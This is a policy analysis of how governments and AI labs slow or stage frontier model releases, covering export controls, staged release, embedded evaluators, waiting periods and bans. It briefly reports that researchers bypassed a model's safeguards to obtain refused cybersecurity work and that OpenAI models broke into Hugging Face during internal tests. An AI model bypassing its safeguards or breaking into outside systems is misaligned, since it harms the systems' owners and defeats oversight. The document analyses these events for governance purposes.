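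Trump's order expressly rules out a compulsory licence. According to Just Security, an online law journal, he could not lawfully have created one without an existing statute or a new law from Congress. The Congressional Research Service notes that under a voluntary design, major developers may decline to take part, officials may define covered models too narrowly, and the review may be too short to find the risks.

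### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used existing export-control law to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the company's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 models. The two share one underlying model, but Fable 5 is for the general public, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and goes to selected organisations. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

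The directive followed reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to do cybersecurity work that it should have refused. The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that, as it understood the method, it consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which other public models could also do. Anthropic argued that applying that standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases.

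Anthropic had a commercial interest in saying so, but more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point about the model's abilities in an open letter. The government published no evidence against it. An anonymous White House official told Politico that the administration had pleaded with Anthropic for hours to cooperate and used export controls only when that failed.

On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, then withdrew the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick's letter, which refers to a new evaluation of "diversion risks", meaning the danger that a controlled technology reaches the wrong people. Fable 5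 returned on 1 July.

The shutdown gave safety testers little extra time. Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had already spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. The public was already using the model by 12 June, so the order worked as a recall. Nobody has published the evaluation that ended the shutdown, so outsiders cannot judge whether the 19 days made Fable 5 any safer.

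Export controls are also an awkward way to slow down a developer, because they limit who may receive a technology. The directive did not stop Americans from using either model, so a company that checked its customers' nationality could have kept serving Americans. The same directive might barely affect a developer that sells mainly to American businesses.

### Twenty companies get GPT-5.6

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were still off the market. It showed the government its plans and the models' abilities, and the government asked it to start with a small group. On 26 June OpenAI gave access to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), and told the government who they were. The administration had cleared a broad launch by 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration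 Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

This is the clearest American case of a government adding time before a general release, and OpenAI could use that time for testing. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes plans to have outside experts keep attacking the safeguards during the preview and to find out whether the safeguards also blocked legitimate work, which is hard to learn without real customers. But companies that OpenAI had picked as trustworthy had little reason to misuse the model, so the preview was probably better at revealing safeguards that blocked legitimate work than at revealing weak ones.

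OpenAI did not want the arrangement to become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, including people who defend computer networks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, supported extensive safety testing but wrote on X, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers," according to TechCentral.

### A licence in all but name?

The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August and invited companies to the White House to discuss it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents and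 reached an agreement with the government that month, but the White House then withheld key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article on the legal site Lawfare. Outsiders still do not know which models the system covers, who can read the framework, or whether a participating company may also share its models with foreign governments.

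Adam Conner works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, and made the fuller argument in the center's article on the subject. He accepts that no single step created a licence, but argues that the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. In his view, the shutdown of Fable 5 shows other companies what may happen if they refuse.

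OpenAI's behaviour fits this account. Two weeks after the directive to Anthropic, it accepted the limits and called them "the strongest path to broader availability", as a company waiting for permission might. But this evidence comes from two companies in one summer. A licensing system would make every developer of a covered model wait for approval, and while the framework stays secret, outsiders cannot tell whether later models had to wait or whether any company released one without asking.

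### Fewer testers, for a while

The US government has also tried to reduce testing before release. It asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute before releasing them, but later reversed that decision, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times that cites a Telegraph report of 11 October. The companies and the White House did not immediately comment.

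If the request had stood, developers could have lost the institute's findings without releasing any model sooner, because companies already fit such tests into their schedules.

On 9 October Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. These reports could help testers look for the same fault in the next model, but they don't allow more time to examine the current one.

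### Four layers and no brake

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Trump called the one-page agreement "morally binding". Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of its text, which commits each company to four layers of controls and audits:

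1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that the controls are "operating as intended" and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
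4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work, receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. It also doesn't specify a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

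None of the four layers sets a minimum testing time, a level of danger at which a company must stop, or a limit on development speed, so the labs in Gan's model keep racing under them. The auditors would check whether a company's controls work as the company intended, so a three-day test would pass if the company intended to test each model for three days.

A board committee is the most likely source of delay, since its members could insist that a problem be fixed before launch. They would have to oppose managers who had promised customers a date. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

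### Publishing a report is not waiting

Compliance with California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, is mandatory. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes an approach in which companies design their own safety practices and publish the evidence for them, and public bodies check the claims. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report on each new frontier model before or at its release, and report serious incidents to the state.

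Our company could publish its report at nine in the morning on 1 June and open the model to the public one minute later, because both can happen at the same time. No official has to read the report first. The company would still comply if it had tested the model for only three days, provided that it followed its own framework and described its tests accurately.

The law could slow a release indirectly. A false statement can lead to a fine, so a company lawyer who has to approve the published account may ask for a test that the engineers skipped. But a $1 million fine equals about 12 minutes of Anthropic's fixed computing commitments, if the company spreads them evenly over ten years.

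New York's RAISE Act and a law in Illinois take a similar approach. The New York legislature first passed a stronger bill that would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Lawmakers removed that ban when they brought the act closer to California's law. The ban would not have set a waiting period, but it would have made a hasty release illegal in itself.

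The Carnegie report defends California's SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for better rules later, since acting too early may lock in bad rules, while waiting may leave the public exposed. The law could help lawmakers judge when a delay is justified, but nobody knows how many faults another month of testing finds. Estimating that would require companies to publish how long their testers had and what they found each week, which the law does not require.

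### Early notice in Europe

The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Digital Omnibus did not postpone them. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. Providers usually know how much computing power they plan to use, so the AI Office can learn of a model before training ends and ask about it before release. But it cannot require the provider to delay release until the answers satisfy it.

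The largest fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could pay €1.2 billion, enough to affect a decision about whether to test for three more weeks. But while a company can be fined for failing to evaluate a model properly, the law does not specify how long a proper evaluation must take.

The code of practice in effect delays release by giving outside evaluators 20 working days. This is the closest any of these rules comes to a minimum testing time, although companies can choose not to sign the code and can run the 20 days alongside their own tests. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties only since August 2026, too recently to show whether European rules have lengthened the short testing periods that testers complain about.

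### Too much discretion, too little force

Some critics think the US government now has too much power over AI releases, and others think its rules are too weak. Both can be correct, because the published US rules let a company release what it likes, but the power officials used in June had almost no published limits.

Michelle De Mooy, a consultant on AI policy, accepts in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) that governments have good reason to review models with advanced cyber abilities, but she objects to the lack of published thresholds and deadlines. For decades, American export rules listed the encryption key lengths that required a licence, while officials kept their assessment methods secret. The government could likewise publish thresholds for AI models and keep its assessment methods secret.

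Secrecy is partly justified, since a developer that knew the exact tests could train a model to score just below the threshold. But officials could publish a deadline or a right of appeal without revealing any test. Drug companies know what kind of trials the FDA expects and when the agency should decide.

An official with that much discretion can also favour some companies over others. Conner imagines a president who holds back one company's model while approving a rival's, perhaps a rival in which the president's family has invested. The James Madison Institute, which is far from Conner politically, expects any checkpoint on releases to become "a tool of political power" for later administrations.

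Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court when the Commerce Department acted against it, so people have reason to suspect a grudge. But the government also restricted GPT-5.6, whose developer had no such dispute. The government's lack of preparation may explain the restrictions as much as any grudge does. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, told Politico that officials had not hired the experts they needed and had ended up with an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" of approval, according to PYMNTS.

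The weakness of the written rules matters most when companies are racing. If one lab offers the government 30 days after finishing its own tests and its rival offers none, the first lab loses a month. De Mooy suspects the labs have cooperated because resisting would be worse for them. A company that stopped believing the threat of export controls would have little reason to wait.

Giving CAISI's findings legal force would remove that choice, but the Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if it can trigger an order against their products. Anthropic let the government test Fable 5's safeguards for weeks before launch and still had to withdraw the model.

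## How could AI deployment be slowed or staged?

Under most current rules, a company decides when its own model is ready, and its rivals' plans influence that decision. Governments and companies could change this in several ways, from letting a few customers use a model first to outlawing the most powerful AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the most detailed plan from inside the industry in three 2026 essays: *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June), *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September) and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November). Amodei has an interest in the outcome, since the law he proposes would also bind Anthropic's rivals.

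### Staged release to vetted users

In a staged release, a developer gives the model to a small group of vetted users, fixes the faults they find and then widens access. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Staging eases the pressure of a promised launch date because the company can start selling while testing continues.

Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release between February and June 2026, which gives a rough idea of what a company can lose by holding back. Amodei later wrote on X that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical article by Tech Trenches. This is the company's own estimate, and it doesn't show how much harm the delay prevented.

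The first group also has to be large enough to reveal faults. If 100 users each run ten sessions a day, a fault that occurs once in 10,000 sessions will appear about every ten days. A fault that occurs once in 10 million sessions would take about 27 years to appear, so the developer has to widen access in steps and keep looking for rarer faults.

Staged release does not limit a company's own use of its models. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. A lab that did this could still use its strongest models to build the next ones. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal tests, and vetting customers would not have prevented that. A company that stages its releases may also lose customers to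 a rival that releases a similar model to everyone at once.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company for an outside organisation, with roughly an employee's access. In September, Amodei proposed that such evaluators check whether a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks.

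Placing evaluators inside AI companies would give evaluators more time for testing. Testers who get three days with a finished model spend some of that time waiting for answers. An evaluator inside the company could follow a model for months and would probably notice if managers cut a test. At Boeing, staff knew about a worrying simulator result for years without telling the FAA. An inspector with access to the same documents might have found it.

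Anthropic committed to the idea in September and has since brought in METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would adopt it too. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz praises both commitments but finds that the labs are not giving evaluators everything an employee can see, partly to protect trade secrets.

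A company that lets evaluators in voluntarily can also send them away, which is why Amodei now wants a law to require access at every frontier company. Even with a law, evaluators may come to share the assumptions of the people they work beside. American regulators had examiners stationed at Citigroup before the 2008 financial crisis, and the bank still needed a government rescue. Bank supervision is good evidence that embedding evaluators is workable, but only weak evidence that it prevents disasters. Embedded evaluators also delay deployment only if someone can act on what they find.

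### Safety cases and a ceiling on risk

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British nuclear operators need one before they can run a plant. If AI developers needed one before training or releasing a more capable model, the burden of proof would be on them, as it is on drug companies. Testers who wanted more time could point to gaps in the argument, and managers could not release the model until someone had filled them.

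One proposal in Amodei's November plan would let authorities block training or deployment when a model reaches a certain level of capability without matching safety and security, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Amodei prefers this approach to limiting the computing power that labs may use for research, because it rewards companies for making their models safer.

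OpenAI proposed something similar on the same day. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. One measure would be perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures on a related scale, where lower is better: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. But OpenAI measured these on its own private code, and other labs use different data. Labs can also make a model more capable after the first stage of training without changing its score.

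A risk ceiling goes further, because it limits the danger directly. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives the example of a rule that companies must cause less than a 1% existential risk (a risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster) per month. Independent assessors would estimate the risk, and the government would act on their estimates. Even this ceiling would allow a lot of danger, since a constant 1% a month comes to about 11% over a year. The monthly limit is still far below the risk in Gan's race scenario, where a 75% chance of catastrophe over 18 months works out at about 7.4% a month.

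The AI Futures Project thinks a risk ceiling is probably the ideal system, but that it needs more preparation and would be hard to run well. Aviation engineers can calculate a failure rate from the known failure rates of parts, but nobody has such figures for an AI system that might escape control. One assessor could put the monthly risk at 0.1% and another at 5%, and a company would prefer to hire the first. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project therefore disagrees with Amodei about what to do now, and would cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Inspectors can measure computing power more easily than they can judge a safety argument, but a cap gives a careful lab no advantage over a careless one.

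### Compulsory testing and the power to block a model

In June, Amodei compared AI with cars, aircraft and medicines, and proposed regulation modelled on the FAA. A qualified third party would have to test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. The testers could be officials or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks in those areas, or have it withdrawn after release. In November, Amodei added risk assessments before a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would let the government block those steps too.

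This would make testers less dependent on a company's goodwill. A developer could no longer set its testers' working conditions or ignore their findings, and its domestic rivals would face the same rule. If testers found a serious fault three days before the June launch, the company could not launch anyway. But Amodei's June list includes no minimum testing time, so a regulator short of staff or under political pressure could still approve a model after three days of testing.

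Officials could also abuse the power to block. Amodei wants safeguards against favouritism and a well-defined process, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls" like those critics saw in the Fable 5 shutdown. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so poor. He supports the power anyway, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risk against their own benefit.

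Mowshowitz worries more about weak enforcement. He points out that the major labs already test their models and invite outsiders to test them, so the important question is what happens after a bad result. He expects companies to write reports that satisfy the law without revealing much, and says Anthropic already keeps one safety document for California's SB 53 and another for its real policy. Amodei has seen a related problem in Anthropic's own rules. He writes that when the requirements are a fixed list, those that matter little can take up 95% of the effort while some of the biggest risks are left out.

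Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, proposed a milder alternative in October, based on standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, from the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomes this approach because the agency's standards are usually voluntary and easy to revise. But a lab in a hurry could ignore voluntary standards.

### A wait before a model helps build the next one

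AI companies use their own models to write code and run experiments. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that goes into Anthropic's systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If each model speeds up development of the next, testers will have less time for each one, even if managers don't cut any tests.

Amodei proposes a waiting period to keep the use of AI to improve AI from speeding out of control. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve its successor, and researchers would study the model during that time. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The rule would set the earliest date a company could use the model this way, whereas the FDA's deadlines set the latest date for a decision.

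Waiting to use a new model delays a lab's progress by less than the length of the wait, because the lab keeps working with its previous model. If the new model would make research 20% faster, a lab that waits 60 days does work in that time that would have taken 50 days with the new model, so it loses ten days. If the new model would double the lab's speed, the loss would be 30 days. These losses add up over successive models.

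Lifland's estimate and the one in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) both use the AI Futures Project's simulation of how AI might speed up its own development.

| Measure | Full automation of AI research arrives later by | Automation of nearly all white-collar work arrives later by | Superintelligence arrives later by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
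| 60-day wait | – | – | 126 days |
| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | – |

The two estimates are close, but they don't confirm each other because they rely on the same simulation. Lifland calls his figures highly uncertain. In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's waiting period would not provide that much time, and Lifland recommends a longer one.

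Lifland also generously assumed that the rule would cover every small improvement. Amodei's rule covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could split one large improvement into several small ones and never have to wait. Someone would also have to decide which research counts as safety work, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions better may make it more capable.

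### Six weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic has tried some of these measures itself. It delayed the start of pretraining, the first stage of building a model, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to protect the weights from theft and improve the model's alignment. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes Amodei as saying that no security incident prompted the delay, which he may extend if he is not satisfied by January. Anthropic is also testing a 14-day version of the waiting period, with an exemption for safety and security research. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better, and it limited its staff's use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

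Lifland calculates that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because it affects one stage of one model while the rest of the company's research continues. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher. But the estimate doesn't include any safety gained during the delay. If the extra security work prevents theft of the weights, the benefit will be far greater than that of a three-day postponement.

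Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's account of the delay, as the newsletter Tech Trenches points out, because only Anthropic knew the original date and only Anthropic decides when its safety work is good enough. Its share prospectus had already mentioned a training delay of more than a month in October. A false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk, so the newsletter accepts that the company did postpone something. Anthropic still released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Embedded evaluators could verify the dates if the company let them publish what they found.

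### A slowdown for every lab

In the two-lab example, a speed limit on both labs would remove their reason to hurry. In Gan's model, a shared limit achieves far more than restraint by one lab.

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026 that asked the US government to help make it possible to slow AI development across the whole field. Its central point is that society "may need the option to buy time", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The employees wrote that competitive pressure keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone, and that the technical and political tools for pacing the whole field do not exist. People can support having this option even if they disagree about when to use it.

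Proposals for a limit differ. Lifland wants to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in November that labs agree not to pass a common level of capability until they can monitor their models better. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

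Labs sometimes stop on their own. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost", without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. Exame, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI also dropped a planned release that month after the model did worse in safety tests. But Google rolled out four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. OpenAI's proposed agreement among labs doesn't settle who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke it, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

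Such an agreement could also be illegal. US antitrust law bars competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise between two labs to launch later could look like one even if they made it for safety. In September, Amodei conceded that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". The law has a sensible purpose here, because executives who meet to agree on release dates could also agree on prices.

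Congress could solve the antitrust problem by setting the limit itself, since companies that obey a statute are not conspiring. It could also write a narrow exemption for safety agreements. Until then, labs can probably agree on how to test models and share safety findings, as long as they leave out prices and launch dates. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as hoping that labs will set such standards while lawmakers work.

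### Outlawing superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Casar responded to Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's November essay by writing, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control." A ban would remove the largest incentive to race, but it would do little for hospitals, banks or armies, whose far weaker AI systems would still get hurried reviews.

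To ban superintelligence, lawmakers would have to define it precisely enough for a lab to know, before training, whether a model would fall under the ban. They could limit the computing power used in training, but if the amount needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, as in an estimate Carlsmith cites, they would have to keep lowering the limit. States did ban blinding laser weapons in 1995, before armies used them widely. But those weapons offered armies little that other weapons did not, while superintelligence could bring enormous wealth and power.

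OpenAI's leaders prefer to limit how much smarter than people AI may become and to raise that limit as safety methods improve. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states might build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build it safely. Mowshowitz asks whether Amodei would support a pause that included every country, since only the first reason depends on rivals. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, try hard to negotiate an international slowdown and, if China refused, resume as slowly as the competition allowed.

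### Would new rules entrench the leading labs?

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, argues that regulating labs with "armies of lawyers" would let them write the rules and shut out newcomers. He also objects that Amodei would give officials a kill switch over AI without explaining who controls the officials. Axios reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture".

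Parts of the plan are hard to explain as self-protection. Like the EU's threshold, the rules would spare start-ups with weaker models. Amodei wants states to be free to pass stricter laws and companies that follow the federal rules to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A firm trying to protect itself would usually ask for the opposite. Still, the rules could favor incumbents, whose lawyers would know the regulator well by the time a challenger caught up.

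### Would China overtake a slower America?

Amodei puts US frontier labs at most six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models in most cases. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the gap at six to seven months. If Chinese labs kept their pace, the 126-day delay from a 60-day waiting period would use up about two thirds of a six-and-a-half-month lead.

Chinese labs learn from American ones by training on their models' outputs and copying their methods. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind. If American labs held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese labs would have nothing new to copy in the meantime, so the gap might stay the same or widen. A limit on computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead more, though ChinaTalk doubts the lead would disappear. The argument depends on how much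 of China's progress comes from copying, which is hard to measure from outside.

Models with published weights are harder to slow or stage. An American law could restrict American companies that publish weights, but a staged release or waiting period in California would not affect Chinese models that anyone can download and run. A careful American lab would still avoid causing harm itself and would keep its most dangerous abilities out of reach for some months.

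### What if the governments say no?

President Trump continues to support rapid AI development and more data centres, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, although he has considered a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety. Basu sums up his terms for the companies as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Trump could veto a bill that slowed them down. CyberScoop reports that House Democrats, who won a majority in November, promised to make AI regulation a priority. States can also pass their own laws unless Congress stops them.

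During a Chinese state visit in September, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. After Chernobyl, states similarly agreed to warn each other of nuclear accidents long before they agreed on how to regulate reactors. The hotline doesn't limit either country's AI development, and China's agreement to it doesn't show whether China would accept a limit.

### What would inspectors have to check?

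Under a cross-border limit, each side would have to know where the other's advanced chips are and how they are being used. Few companies make such chips, so inspectors could start from sales records and then count the chips in each data centre. Small projects would be hard to find. A chip that does 400 trillion useful operations a second would take about 800 years to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, but 3,200 of them could do it in 90 days and would fit in one modest building. The largest training runs are harder to hide because they need many times as many chips and much more electricity.

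Learning what the chips are doing is harder, because the same chips can train a model, serve customers or run experiments. Inspectors would need activity records that the owner could not falsify, and they could check those records by rerunning a random sample of the work. To enforce a waiting period, they would also have to tell which uses of a model were helping to build the next one. That requires access to a lab's most valuable secrets, which neither government would readily give to the other's inspectors.

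An agreement could begin with incident reports and lists of data centres, and add inspections and limits as each side gained confidence in the other. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency that could inspect the largest AI projects, require audits and restrict deployment. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said he was favourable to such a body. Its job would be harder than the atomic agency's, because it would need to judge how dangerous a new kind of system is as well as count equipment.

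In his June essay, Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies instead. Members would share chips, coordinate their safety rules and deny chips to outsiders, and each would keep authority over its own affairs. Other countries could join by meeting the coalition's standards. The coalition could start without China's consent, but its rules would not bind Chinese labs until China joined, and denying China chips might make Beijing less willing to negotiate.

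### Rivals, internal use and the length of the wait

The table shows whether each option covers a company's competitors, whether it applies before release, and what determines how long the delay lasts.

| Option | Does it bind all rivals? | Does it cover internal use? | Evidence or calendar? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | No, each company chooses | No | Evidence, if the company waits for it |
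| Embedded evaluators | Only if a law requires them | Yes | Neither, because they set no delay |
| Safety cases with a risk ceiling | Those under the same law | Yes, if the law covers training | Evidence |
| Compulsory testing with power to block | Those under the same law | Yes, in Amodei's November version | Evidence |
| Waiting period | Those under the same law | Only the use of a model to build the next | Calendar, which an agency can extend |
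| Coordinated slowdown | Those that join or fall under the law | Yes, if it limits research | Either |
| Ban on superintelligence | Those under US law, unless other states join | Yes | Neither, because it is permanent |

A fixed waiting period is easier to enforce than a standard of evidence, because an inspector can count 60 days without judging a safety argument. But it delays harmless models unnecessarily and may not be long enough for dangerous ones. Amodei's design sets a minimum period that an agency can extend, which works only if the agency's staff can find a reason to extend it before the 60 days run out.
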